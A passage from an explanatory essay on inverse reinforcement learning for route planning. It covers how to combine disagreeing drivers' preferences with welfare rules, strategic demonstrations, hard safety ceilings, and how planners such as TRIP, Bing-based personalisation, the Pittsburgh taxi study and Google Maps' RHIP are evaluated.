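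A strict requirement to harm nobody can also block useful changes. Suppose the starting policy takes A and C equally often, as pooled cloning does. The hurried driver ranks the routes A, B, C and the cautious driver ranks them C, B, A. Moving probability from A to B goes against the hurried driver's ranking, and moving it from C to B goes against the cautious driver's, so the policy doesn't change. But always taking B would lower the hurried driver's expected cost from 26.75 to 24.5 and the cautious driver's from 42.5 to 38. The rankings alone don't show this because they omit how much better one route is than another.

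### Missing features and disputed directions

Domination is defined only over the recorded features. Suppose a 22-minute route along a residential street has a risk score of 3, but drivers avoid it because it passes a school. It dominates B on travel time and the driver's own crash risk, so a learner would recommend it to everyone who takes B, and it would seem that nobody could object. A cloned policy would be less likely to make this mistake because it copies the turns drivers took. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "oblivious" to notions of fairness outside the measures it receives. They add that if the demonstrators were not well-intentioned, a learner could beat them on every measure and still be unfair.

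Adding features helps with this but makes domination rarer. If features are unrelated, the chance that one random route beats another on all of them halves with each extra feature, from 25% for two features to about 1.6% for six. The drop is smaller when features tend to improve together, as speed and safety do on motorways.

The engineer must also know which direction is better for each feature. Nearly everyone wants shorter trips and fewer crashes, but drivers may disagree about busy streets at night, which some find reassuring and others stressful. When the direction is uncertain, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. This is safe, but it reduces the guaranteed improvement to zero, because any change in the feature makes one of the two versions worse. The learner can then be sure of satisfying everyone only if it spends exactly as much time on busy streets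 as the demonstrator did. If one driver spends ten minutes on them and another spends none, no single route can match both.

Sometimes an engineer could replace a disputed feature with others that people agree about. Drivers who disagree about busy streets might all want less noise and a lower chance of being stranded without help. But this replaces one feature with two, so fewer routes will dominate, and more of the tradeoffs will depend on the slopes.

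## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

A shared minibus needs one policy for all its passengers, and so does an app that shows a default route to users it knows nothing about. Suppose a learner has estimated the tradeoff rates of the hurried and the cautious driver exactly, at 0.5 and 5. It can then calculate each driver's regret for each route.

| Route | Hurried driver's regret | Cautious driver's regret | Total, one of each | Total, nine hurried and one cautious | Largest regret |
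|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 3 |
| C | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 7.5 |

With one driver of each kind, B has both the smallest total regret and the smallest worst regret. With nine hurried drivers and one cautious driver, A has the smallest total regret, but B still has the smallest worst regret. More demonstrations can't settle which criterion is right, because the learner already knows everyone's λ.

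Economists call a rule for combining people's interests a social welfare function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's reward from the normative choice of how to combine the rewards, and describes even equal weighting as such a choice. The utilitarian rule maximises the total benefit, while the egalitarian rule maximises the benefit to whoever is worst off. Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits together, so any policy that leaves someone with nothing scores zero.

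The table applies these rules to the group of ten. For Nash welfare, a driver's benefit is how much less regret they have than they would on their own worst route.

| Rule | Policy | Each hurried driver's average regret | Cautious driver's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always A | 0 | 15 |
| Nash | Half A, half B | 0.75 | 9 |
| Egalitarian, one fixed route | Always B | 1.5 | 3 |
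| Egalitarian, mixtures allowed | B on five trips in six, C on the sixth | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) places such rules in one family, the generalised p-means. A p-mean raises each person's benefit to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, p near 0 gives Nash welfare, and the lower p goes below zero, the more the worst-off person counts. The paper also discusses another difference between rules, which separates the last two rows of the table. A rule can be applied to each trip separately or to the average over many trips. The mixture lowers the worst average regret from 3 to 2.5, but on every sixth trip each hurried driver loses 7.5.

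Pooling the data still involves choosing how to weigh people's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group follows an implicit rule for combining preferences. If drivers' trips are pooled, for example, someone who drives twice as often as another driver counts twice as much. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare function one step earlier, to decide whose feedback to collect.

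An engineer should also check whether everyone needs the same policy. Two policies, one taking A and the other C, would leave all ten drivers with no regret, but every extra policy needs testing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered medical exoskeletons, for which American regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation. Their method sorts users into groups by their good-or-bad ratings of recorded movements and trains one policy for each group. The number of groups is fixed, and the person deploying the robots chooses it. On simulated walking and running robots, with few and noisy ratings, the method scored better on three measures of social welfare than either a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

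### Comparing one person's minutes with another's

Fixing the weight on minutes at 1 was harmless for a single driver, but when we add up regrets across drivers, it becomes a strong assumption that a minute matters equally to everyone. A minute may matter much more to a nurse who is late for a shift than to someone out for a Sunday drive.

Measuring the same preferences in units of risk changes the result. The conversion divides each driver's regrets by their λ, so the hurried driver's regret is 0 under A and 3 under B, while the cautious driver's is 3 under A and 0.6 under B. With one driver of each kind, A now has the smallest total regret, instead of B. The egalitarian rule also depends on the units, because A and B now have the same worst regret, 3.

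*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi as one argument for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. One of the theorem's conditions is that the group accepts whatever all its members accept. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them raises the same problem of deciding for people who disagree.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) argues that behaviour can't reveal the missing scale, since doubling someone's rewards leaves their best policy unchanged. The method therefore uses only each person's ranking of policies, including randomised ones. A policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than it. If the policies are all the mixtures of routes A, B and C, route B ranks at 80% for both drivers, because each driver prefers only a fifth of the mixtures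 to it.

The ranks can still be combined in several ways. The Borda rule, borrowed from voting, adds them up. With nine hurried drivers and one cautious driver, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so the rule selects A. Quantile fairness maximises the lowest rank and selects B. Comparing ranks instead of minutes therefore still leaves a choice between maximising the total and improving the worst case.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always ranks at about 37% or higher for everyone, however many people there are. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because ranks depend on which other policies are available. If the city adds the 40-minute road with a risk score of 8, B's rank rises from 80% to almost 99% for both drivers, though B is no better than before.

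The experiment tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and a random factor set the size of that person's penalties. The table shows Nash welfare, calculated after rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
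|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule nearly ignored one person. But the test favours the ranking rules, because the researchers varied the scale of people's rewards and then removed that scale before scoring. If the larger penalties meant some people really had more to lose, giving them more weight could be justified.

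### When everyone wants nearly the same thing

The choice of rule matters less if people's preferences are close together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that each demonstrator's weights are a common set of weights plus random noise, and that each demonstrator acts optimally for their own weights. The aim is to find a policy that performs well under the common weights.

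Their first theorem shows that a learner that matches the demonstrators' average features earns almost the same reward as a policy that picks one demonstrator at random for each trip and copies them, given enough demonstrators and long enough recordings. With two features that can each total at most 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 53,000 demonstrators to bring the difference in reward below 1.

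The second theorem bounds how far that random copying is expected to fall short of the best policy. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ and there are d features, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to d × σ, so the learner does well when people nearly agree. The shortfall doesn't vanish as more people join, because the new people also follow slightly wrong weights.

In the worst case, no algorithm can do better, even with unlimited data. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task in which two different sets of common weights produce exactly the same pattern of behaviour but have different best actions.

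They found a way to do better in some tasks that involve a single decision. Suppose the common λ is 2, so that B is best, but individual drivers' values follow a bell curve around 2 with a standard deviation of 3, so some are negative, which the model allows. About 37% of drivers take A, 32% take B and 31% take C. A learner that copied the most popular choice would pick A. A learner that knows the spread can instead search for the common λ that predicts these shares, find 2 and recommend B. In simulations with 500 people, this approach nearly always found the best option, even in many cases where that option was not the most popular.

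The method assumes that the demonstrators' rewards are noisy versions of a common reward. If half of the trips use A and half use C, the same search gives a λ of 2.25 and recommends B. B may be a good compromise between the hurried and the cautious driver, but the theorems give no reason to think so, because neither driver's λ is a noisy version of 2.25. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that when rewards diverge widely, the combined policy may not be coherent behaviour. They also note that learning from a group may produce undesirable behaviour if the group's values don't centre on a reasonable moral system.

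### Asking someone to set the balance

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn a separate reward for each expert and then ask a person how to balance them:

1. Run adversarial IRL on each expert's demonstrations, and divide each learned reward by the total that the expert's own policy earns.
2. Start with every combination of non-negative weights on these rewards, up to a maximum size, equally likely.
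3. Train a policy on the rewards, combined with the average of the weights that are still plausible.
4. Show the person two of the policy's attempts and ask which is better, choosing a pair whose answer should rule out many weights.
5. Update the probabilities of the weights with the logit formula, and return to step 3.

In MORAL's first simulated test, a robot had to escort six lost people and spend as much time as possible at a fire extinguisher. It had a hand-written reward for the extinguisher and learned the value of helping people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 questions, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 questions, a method that learned everything from comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, which partly explains the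 gap.

In the second test, the experts really disagreed. One helped people and the other cleaned dirty tiles. The third task, delivering packages, had a hand-written reward. The researchers varied the desired ratio of the three tasks, and 25 questions were usually enough to come close to it. When 10% of the answers were random, the policies ended up noticeably further from the target. All the experts and answers were simulated.

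MORAL finds a balance efficiently, but one person decides what that balance is. On the invented roads, giving the hurried driver's cost a weight of w and the cautious driver's a weight of 1 − w produces a λ of 5 − 4.5w, before any rescaling of the rewards. The machine then takes C when w is below about 33%, A when w is above about 89%, and B in between. It will learn to take A if the hurried driver answers the questions and C if the cautious driver does. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods cannot decide which values a machine should have.

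### Reasons to demonstrate dishonestly

People who know that their trips will affect a shared policy may stop driving as they normally would. Suppose the machine averages the two drivers' rates. Honest demonstrations give an average of 2.75, and the machine takes B. If the cautious driver pretends to have a λ of 7, the average rises to 3.75 and the machine takes C. The cautious driver's regret falls from 3 to 0, while the hurried driver's rises from 1.5 to 7.5. The hurried driver can't easily counter this, because even pretending to have a λ of 0 would lower the average only to 3.5, where B and C tie.

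Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show how to calculate the best exaggeration against feature matching. If there are N demonstrators, one of them should aim for

features to demonstrate = N × (features they want from the machine) − (sum of everyone else's features).

The hurried driver wants 20 minutes and 6 units of risk. If the cautious driver demonstrates C, the hurried driver's target is 2 × 20 − 30 = 10 minutes and 2 × 6 − 1 = 11 units of risk. No such route exists here, but on a larger network the hurried driver could look for a faster, riskier route than A. The calculation is quick, so the learner can't rely on its difficulty to deter the driver.

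In an earlier paper of the same name, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of exaggeration against maximum entropy IRL on a small grid with two simulated people. Honesty was the best strategy only when the two had similar preferences.

A cleverer way of combining trips can't remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a voting rule gives everybody a best vote that doesn't depend on how others vote, it must limit the result to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to demonstrations by treating each one as a vote. The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. When they disagree only about λ, the machine could use the median driver's rate, which a driver above the median can't raise by exaggerating. But with nine hurried drivers and one cautious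 driver, a machine using the median takes A and ignores the cautious driver. Fickinger and colleagues consider such restrictions on preferences unrealistic for most tasks. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a weaker standard, which allows people a small incentive to misreport.

Their own remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences. To fake a λ of 7, the cautious driver might have to spend six extra minutes avoiding one unit of risk, when avoiding it is worth only five minutes to them. Each fake trip therefore gives the driver a regret of 1. If ten fake trips are enough to switch the machine from B to C, the driver loses 10, then gains 3 on every shared trip, and is ahead after four.

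People are guaranteed to demonstrate honestly only when they care enough about their own demonstrations relative to what the machine does later. In a vote with three people and three options, a voter whose first choice seems unlikely to win may do better by backing their second. If votes have no other consequences, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to do this in some situation. The share falls to a ninth if each voter must also live once with the option they vote for, and cares about that as much as about the group's result. A car that learns from a week of commuting and then drives for years is much closer to the case where votes have no other consequences.

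Even honest demonstrations can fail to show a good compromise, such as B, if it is nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues propose taking turns and rewarding a person only for choosing something they haven't chosen before, which encourages them to reveal their full ranking.

### Limits that preferences cannot buy out

Under the utilitarian, Borda and median rules, a large enough group of hurried drivers can outvote the cautious ones. The egalitarian rule and quantile fairness protect a cautious minority, but even these rules select A if every driver is hurried. An engineer could add a limit, such as a ceiling of 4 on the crash-risk score, which excludes A whatever the drivers prefer. This would help because the drivers' rates may leave out the risk to pedestrians, who recorded no trips, and the estimated rates may be wrong. Drivers also can't change a fixed ceiling by driving strategically.

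Other rewards can outweigh a norm that the machine learns from demonstrations, so such a norm is not a limit of this kind. In the second MORAL test, both experts avoided breaking vases. When the researchers used only the two learned rewards and gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the robot still learned to break fewer. When they added the delivery reward, which ignored vases, the robot broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased. Some policies still delivered packages without breaking vases, but this depended on the balance between the rewards. The norm is safe from contrary answers only if every reward in the sum supports it. A firm limit has to be applied outside the sum, for example by removing routes that violate it before the machine compares the rest.

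The objection, which is correct, is that the ceiling is itself a judgment about how much time safety is worth. For the group of ten, a ceiling of 4 replaces A with B and raises the total regret from 15 to 16.5. Lowering the ceiling from 3 to 2.9 leaves only C and raises the total to 67.5. A planner using the group's average λ of 0.95 would also choose B if someone raised that rate above 1, and C if someone raised it above 3.5.

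Every other rule here also contains a judgment, so the objection doesn't show that limits are a mistake. Pedestrians and regulators can at least see and dispute a ceiling, whereas the judgment in an average is hidden in the choice of demonstrators. Whoever sets the ceiling also has to decide whether it applies to each trip or to the average risk across trips. A ceiling of 4 on every trip forbids A, while a ceiling of 4 on the average allows A on one trip in three if the others use B. On ice, when every risk score triples, a per-trip ceiling of 4 leaves only C and a ceiling of 2 leaves no route, so they also have to decide whether the car then stays at home or takes the safest road available.

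## Route planners trained on real drivers, and how they are judged

Route planners trained on real drivers work mostly with time, distance, turns and types of road. Their published feature lists don't include crash risk, so a limit on it would be hard to add. Some planners learn one driver's preferences, while others learn those of a taxi fleet or of everyone in a region.

### One driver's weights

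The Adaptive Route Advisor, which Rogers and colleagues described in 1999, keeps separate weights for each driver. For every trip it offers at least two routes. One is the best under the driver's current weights, and another uses different weights to explore what else the driver might like. The driver can also ask for other routes, such as a shorter one or one with fewer turns. The system assumes that the driver prefers the selected route to all the others shown.

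If the current weights already give the selected route a lower cost than a rejected one, nothing changes. Otherwise the system applies this update:

new weights = old weights + η × (features of rejected route − features of selected route),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the weights start at 1 on minutes and 5 on crash risk, and the hurried driver selects A over C. Route C has ten more minutes and five fewer units of risk, so with η = 0.1 the weights become 2 and 4.5. C still has the lower cost, 64.5 compared with 67, so the system repeats the update and reaches 3 and 4. Now A costs less than C. But λ is 1.33, so the planner would recommend B. If the driver then selects A over B, two more updates bring λ down to 0.94, and the planner recommends A.

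In a test on paper, 24 people each ranked four routes for each of 20 trips around Palo Alto: the fastest, the shortest, the one with the fewest turns and the one with the fewest intersections. Each ranking gives six comparisons between pairs, or 120 per person. For all 24 people, weights trained on some of a person's comparisons predicted that person's other comparisons better than chance. A single set of weights trained on all 2,880 comparisons was right close to 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

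The pooled result suggests wide disagreement but may exaggerate it, because the update never converges when comparisons contradict one another, and the pooled weights may not be the best single set. The personal results may look slightly better than they should, because some comparisons from one ranking imply others. For example, someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

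Many of the learned weights were also negative. One person's weights implied that they would accept an extra turn only if the route was also at least 1,027 feet longer. Rogers and colleagues attributed the negative weights to the choice of routes. Each route was the best on one feature, so the data never showed that people prefer a shorter route when all else is equal. Too large an update step can also make a weight negative, as in the invented example. With η = 1.5, the first update would put the weight on crash risk at −2.5, and the system would leave it there because it would then rank A above C. Rogers and colleagues' claim that their planner never recommends a dominated route holds only while the weights are positive.

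### Roads a driver already knows

In *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)* (2006), Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz tried to personalise routes without naming the features that drivers care about. They recorded 102 people around Seattle by GPS for about two weeks each, which gave them 2,517 journeys. They pooled these records to estimate traffic speeds on each road for each 15-minute period of the day, separately for weekdays and weekends.

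For each journey, TRIP then divides the duration of the fastest route by the duration of the driver's own route, and averages these ratios over each driver's journeys to get r. The planner multiplies the time on every road the driver has used before by r and leaves the times for other roads unchanged. A driver with r = 0.8 therefore gets a familiar route even if it takes up to 25% longer than an unfamiliar one.

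TRIP's routes matched the driver's actual route on 46.6% of journeys, with a match defined as 95% of the distance overlapping. The fastest route under the same traffic estimates matched on 34.5%, and the route from a conventional planner that ignored the time of day matched on 30%. Only 10.8% of journeys had the same driver and endpoints as another, so TRIP did more than repeat old journeys.

But TRIP learns which roads a driver uses without learning why. Suppose the cautious driver has taken C once and never A, and on another journey took the fastest road because it was also the safest. The ratios are 0.67 and 1, so r is 0.83. TRIP counts C as 25 minutes and A as 20, and recommends A. In an unfamiliar town it would recommend the fastest route whatever the driver's r. Letchner and colleagues assumed that drivers weren't taking longer routes out of ignorance, and acknowledged that they could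 not distinguish ignorance from preference in their data.

Delling, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Navigation Made Personal*, gave each driver a full cost function, which works even on roads the driver has never used. They started from the formula behind Bing Maps, which has more than 50 adjustable numbers for speeds, delays and turns. Their algorithm changes one number at a time and keeps the changes that bring the planned routes closer to the driver's GPS records. When it finds no more improvements, it tries changes that leave the match no better or worse, then gives ten times the weight to the trips it still predicts badly.

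One test of personalised route planning used GPS data from 85 drivers in Washington State. It measured the share of GPS points, on trips held back from training, that lay within 10 metres of the planned route. Personal cost functions raised this share by 5.4 percentage points on average, from about 72% to 77%, and improved the fit for 95% of drivers. Some of the learned functions favoured motorways, while others avoided turns.

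The remaining 23% is probably due more to the drivers than to the algorithm. When Delling and colleagues generated trips from a known cost function, the algorithm needed only 64 trips to recover a cost function that was almost 99% similar. Real drivers may be inconsistent, care about things that the formula omits, or change with the context. Preliminary tests suggested that separate cost functions for different times of day would improve the fit. *Toward personalized, context-aware routing* also studies how to identify an individual driver's context-dependent preferences from past trips.

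The personal functions were compared with Bing's standard settings, so the 5.4-point gain doesn't measure how much drivers disagree. Some of it might have come from a single set of numbers that was better for everybody. Comparing the personal functions with one function trained on all 85 drivers would show how much of the gain came from personalization.

### One set of costs for 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) fitted such a shared function to taxi drivers' routes, but did not compare it with functions fitted to individual drivers. The 25 drivers covered over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The researchers used 22 features to describe each road's type, speed and number of lanes, and the direction of each turn. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

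| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, works poorly when drivers are inconsistent because it requires weights that make the recorded route better than every alternative by a clear margin. Maximum entropy IRL gave the average trip a log probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the turn-by-turn model, so a typical trip was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy IRL.

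These gains are solid but modest, and they show how well one set of costs predicts trips by drivers in the same fleet. Professional taxi drivers may agree more than other people do. Ziebart and colleagues wrote that the method could easily be personalised by observing one user, but the published results don't report accuracy for individual drivers.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a road network with hundreds of millions of segments. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million, all from one two-week period. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and took 13 minutes. The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

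The road network was too big to train on all at once, so Barnes and colleagues divided it into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. The same rewards therefore apply to every driver in a region. The largest version has 360 million parameters in total because it combines a neural network that computes rewards from the features with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

Maximum entropy IRL considers every possible route to the destination, which is slow on a network of this size. Considering only the single best route is much faster but copes poorly with inconsistent drivers. The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), does the first for a limited number of steps, H, and the second after that:

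1. Under the current rewards, use a standard shortest-path search to find the best total reward from each segment to the destination.
2. Starting from these totals, run H rounds of the maximum entropy calculation. This gives each turn a probability that reflects all the ways to drive the next H segments, followed by the best route from there.
3. From points along the recorded trip, follow these probabilities for H turns, then take the best route.
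4. Compare the roads used with those the driver took, and raise the rewards of roads that the driver used more than the model predicted.

With H = 0, RHIP is essentially maximum margin planning, and with no limit on H, it is maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this may be because people also consider the next stretch of road in detail and approximate the rest.

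Training the route planner on real drivers raised the share of car trips worldwide that exactly matched the recommended route from 42.8% to 49.6%. The lower figure is for the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads; without the penalties, the share was 38.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in a smaller set of cities, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

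Results for cars in nine test cities show where the improvement came from.

| Rewards | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% |
| RHIP, separate adjustment for each segment | 49.3% |
| RHIP, network and segment adjustments | 50.3% |

The segment adjustments helped more than the neural network did. They also have the weakest connection to preferences, because they can correct mistakes in the map. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives the example of a road in Nottingham with a large gate. Google Maps had marked the road as private and sent drivers on a long detour, although the gate was almost never closed. The trained model learned from people who drove through that it could use the road. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show how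 anyone trades time against comfort or risk, and it wouldn't help with a new road.

Barnes and colleagues also found that regional models performed worse outside their own regions. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, which is plausible. But drivers in different regions could have the same preferences and still produce this result if travel-time predictions were less accurate in one region, or if "unpaved" meant a smooth gravel road in one place and deep mud in another.

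Even if preferences do vary by region, a regional model gives a hurried driver and a cautious driver the same route when they live on the same street. Barnes and colleagues name personalisation as future work and suggest a hierarchical model, citing Choi and Kim's work on multiple reward functions. Personalisation would require records that link each driver's trips, but the trips in the Google dataset are de-identified. Delling and colleagues proposed a way around this with a method that needed less than 30 seconds per driver for almost everyone, so a car could learn its driver's preferences without sending the trips anywhere.

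### Learning from people who follow directions

All of Google's training trips came from people using navigation. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, data collection for turn-by-turn directions begins shortly after the driver taps Start. By then the driver has seen at least one suggested route, and many drivers will follow it. Rogers and colleagues warned in 1999 that a driven route doesn't show a preference when the driver is lost or following directions.

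Suppose that 60% of drivers would take route A if left alone and 40% would take route C, but the app suggests C and half of each group follows the suggestion. Then 70% of recorded trips use C and 30% use A. A learner would conclude that most drivers prefer C, and its recommendation of C would match 70% of trips. If the app had suggested A, 80% of recorded trips would have used A, so either suggestion would appear to be right.

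This bias probably doesn't explain the improvement in Google Maps. When the trips were recorded, people were presumably getting directions from the older planner, so following them would, if anything, favour that planner, yet the new one matched more trips. The bias matters more for later rounds of training, when the trips will partly reflect the new planner's suggestions. Navigation users may also differ from other drivers, because people who know the way have less reason to switch it on.

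An engineer could reduce the bias by recording which routes the app offered and modelling the driver's choice among them, as in a stated-choice survey. Departures from the directions would be especially informative if the engineer could tell them from missed turns. Varying the suggestions at random would be better still. Barnes mentions live experiments comparing versions of Maps, but reports only that they showed "intuitive wins" for users.

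### The highest possible match

When no expert defines the right route, a natural way to judge a planner is by how often its suggestions match the routes drivers took, but the highest possible match rate depends on how much drivers disagree. If 60% of drivers take route A and 40% take route C, no single suggestion can match more than 60% of trips. A planner given the driver's identity could match all of them.

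Inconsistency lowers both limits. Suppose every driver misses a turn on one trip in five and ends up on B. The personal planner can then match at most 80% of trips, and the single suggestion at most 48%. The difference between the two limits is the most that personalisation could add. The match rate alone therefore doesn't show whether Google's 49.6% is nearly as good as one suggestion can be or far below the limit.

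Estimating the limit requires many trips between the same two places in similar conditions. With few trips, the estimate is too high. If drivers split 60 to 40 between two routes and only two trips are on record, both trips will follow the same route 52% of the time. The most common route on record then accounts for an average of 76% of trips, although the true limit is 60%.

The published match rates are also hard to compare because each study defines a match differently. TRIP required 95% of the distance to overlap, the taxi study 90% and Google 100%. An average Google car trip has about 100 segments, and one wrong segment makes the whole trip a miss.

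### Measures that disagree

Suppose six hurried drivers and four cautious ones always take their own best routes. Different measures then favour different policies.

| Policy | Exact matches | Average regret | Regret of the worst-off driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 6 | 15 |
| Always B | 0% | 2.1 | 3 |
| Always C | 40% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| A on 60% of trips and C on 40%, at random | 52% | 5.4 | 9 |
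| Each driver's own route | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Among the single routes, B is the worst by exact match and the best by both measures of regret. Exact match penalizes a route that is slightly worse for the driver as much as one that is terrible for them.

Measuring how much the planned route overlaps with the driver's gives partial credit, which is useful when the two differ by a single side street. But it counts every kilometre equally, so a planned route can share 95% of its distance with the driver's and still include a junction the driver was trying to avoid.

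Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the recorded trips, is higher when the model's probabilities reflect how drivers' choices vary. Suppose drivers take route A on 60% of trips and route C on 40%. A model that gives A a probability of 60% and C 40% has an average log probability of −0.67. One that gives A 99% and C 1% averages −1.85, because it gives a probability of only 1% to the route taken on 40% of trips. Yet both models would recommend A and match the same trips. In Google's nine test cities, RHIP with segment adjustments alone matched 49.3% of car trips, compared with 45.5% for RHIP with a weighted sum of features. But its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 26.7 compared with 3.9. The model with segment adjustments is therefore better for recommending a single route, while the weighted-sum model is much better for predicting the range of routes that people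 will take.

Regret is the measure closest to what matters to a driver, but calculating it requires knowing the driver's weights. If the engineer estimates these from the same trips that trained the planner, a planner with the wrong weights can score a regret of zero. A fairer test would estimate the weights separately, for example by asking drivers to choose between routes they haven't driven. Adding up regrets across drivers also again raises the problem of comparing one person's minutes with another's.

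Delling and colleagues suggest judging a list of routes instead of a single one. A trip would count as matched if it was close to any of, say, three alternatives. Offering both A and C would then match everyone, even if the planner had no information about who was driving. The measure suits an app that shows several options, but adding routes to a list can never lower its score, so only lists of the same length can be compared fairly.

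### Who is in the test

An average over trips can hide who gets the bad recommendations. A planner with a 60% match rate could suit every driver on 60% of their trips, or suit six drivers in ten on every trip and the other four on none. Averaging over trips also gives frequent drivers more weight. In the data from Washington State, one of the 85 drivers made 8,608 of the 34,708 trips, almost a quarter. Delling and colleagues avoided this by scoring each driver separately.

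Google trained its planner on trips from earlier dates and tested it on later ones, so the same person's commute could appear in both sets. This is a reasonable test of how well the planner will serve its current users. To test how well it would serve new users, engineers would need to keep all of some drivers' trips out of the training data.

A personal planner needs a further test because it starts with no data on a new driver. Engineers can give it the trips of a driver left out of training, one at a time, and measure how quickly its predictions improve. In the example with six hurried and four cautious drivers, the planner can match at most 60% of first trips. One trip on A or C identifies the driver's type, so the planner can match every trip after that.

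### Whether people want to be imitated

Every measure based on matching assumes that people want the machine to do what they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test this assumption for driving style. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They generally preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the driving situation.

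This is a reason to ask people whether they want safer routes than the ones they take, but it doesn't prove that they do, because style and route are different choices. Suppose the hurried driver has λ = 0.5 at the wheel and λ = 1.5 as a passenger. A self-driving car that takes A matches this person's record perfectly. As a passenger, though, the person would have a cost of 29 on A and 27.5 on B, a regret of 1.5 on every trip. Evaluators could detect this regret from passengers' ratings, but not by comparing the car with their past driving.

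A setting lets people ask for behavior that differs from their own. Tesla's driver-assistance software gained a slow profile called Sloth and a fast one called Mad Max in October 2025. Such profiles are simple to use, but the carmaker decides what goes into each one. A person who wants to drive fast but rarely change lanes may find that neither suits them. Route planners have long had settings such as "avoid tolls" and "avoid highways". Delling and colleagues thought these were too crude, but also that few people could set dozens of weights by hand, because they would have to decide how many U-turns are as bad as a toll.

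Google has since moved towards showing drivers the tradeoff and letting them choose. In 2026, Maps began to show when an alternative route would take longer but have less traffic, or be faster but have a toll (The Shortcut, *Google Maps just got the 'biggest navigation upgrade in over a decade'*). It also gives a reason for the route it recommends (Jacobs, *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*). In November, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) announced route tips in Ask Maps, the app's conversational assistant.

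If the app showed the minutes and crash risk for routes A, B and C, the hurried driver and the cautious driver could each pick their own best route, and the app wouldn't have to learn either driver's λ. The Shortcut describes tradeoffs involving time, traffic and tolls, but not crash risk, so a driver who wanted to avoid crashes would still have to guess which route was safer.
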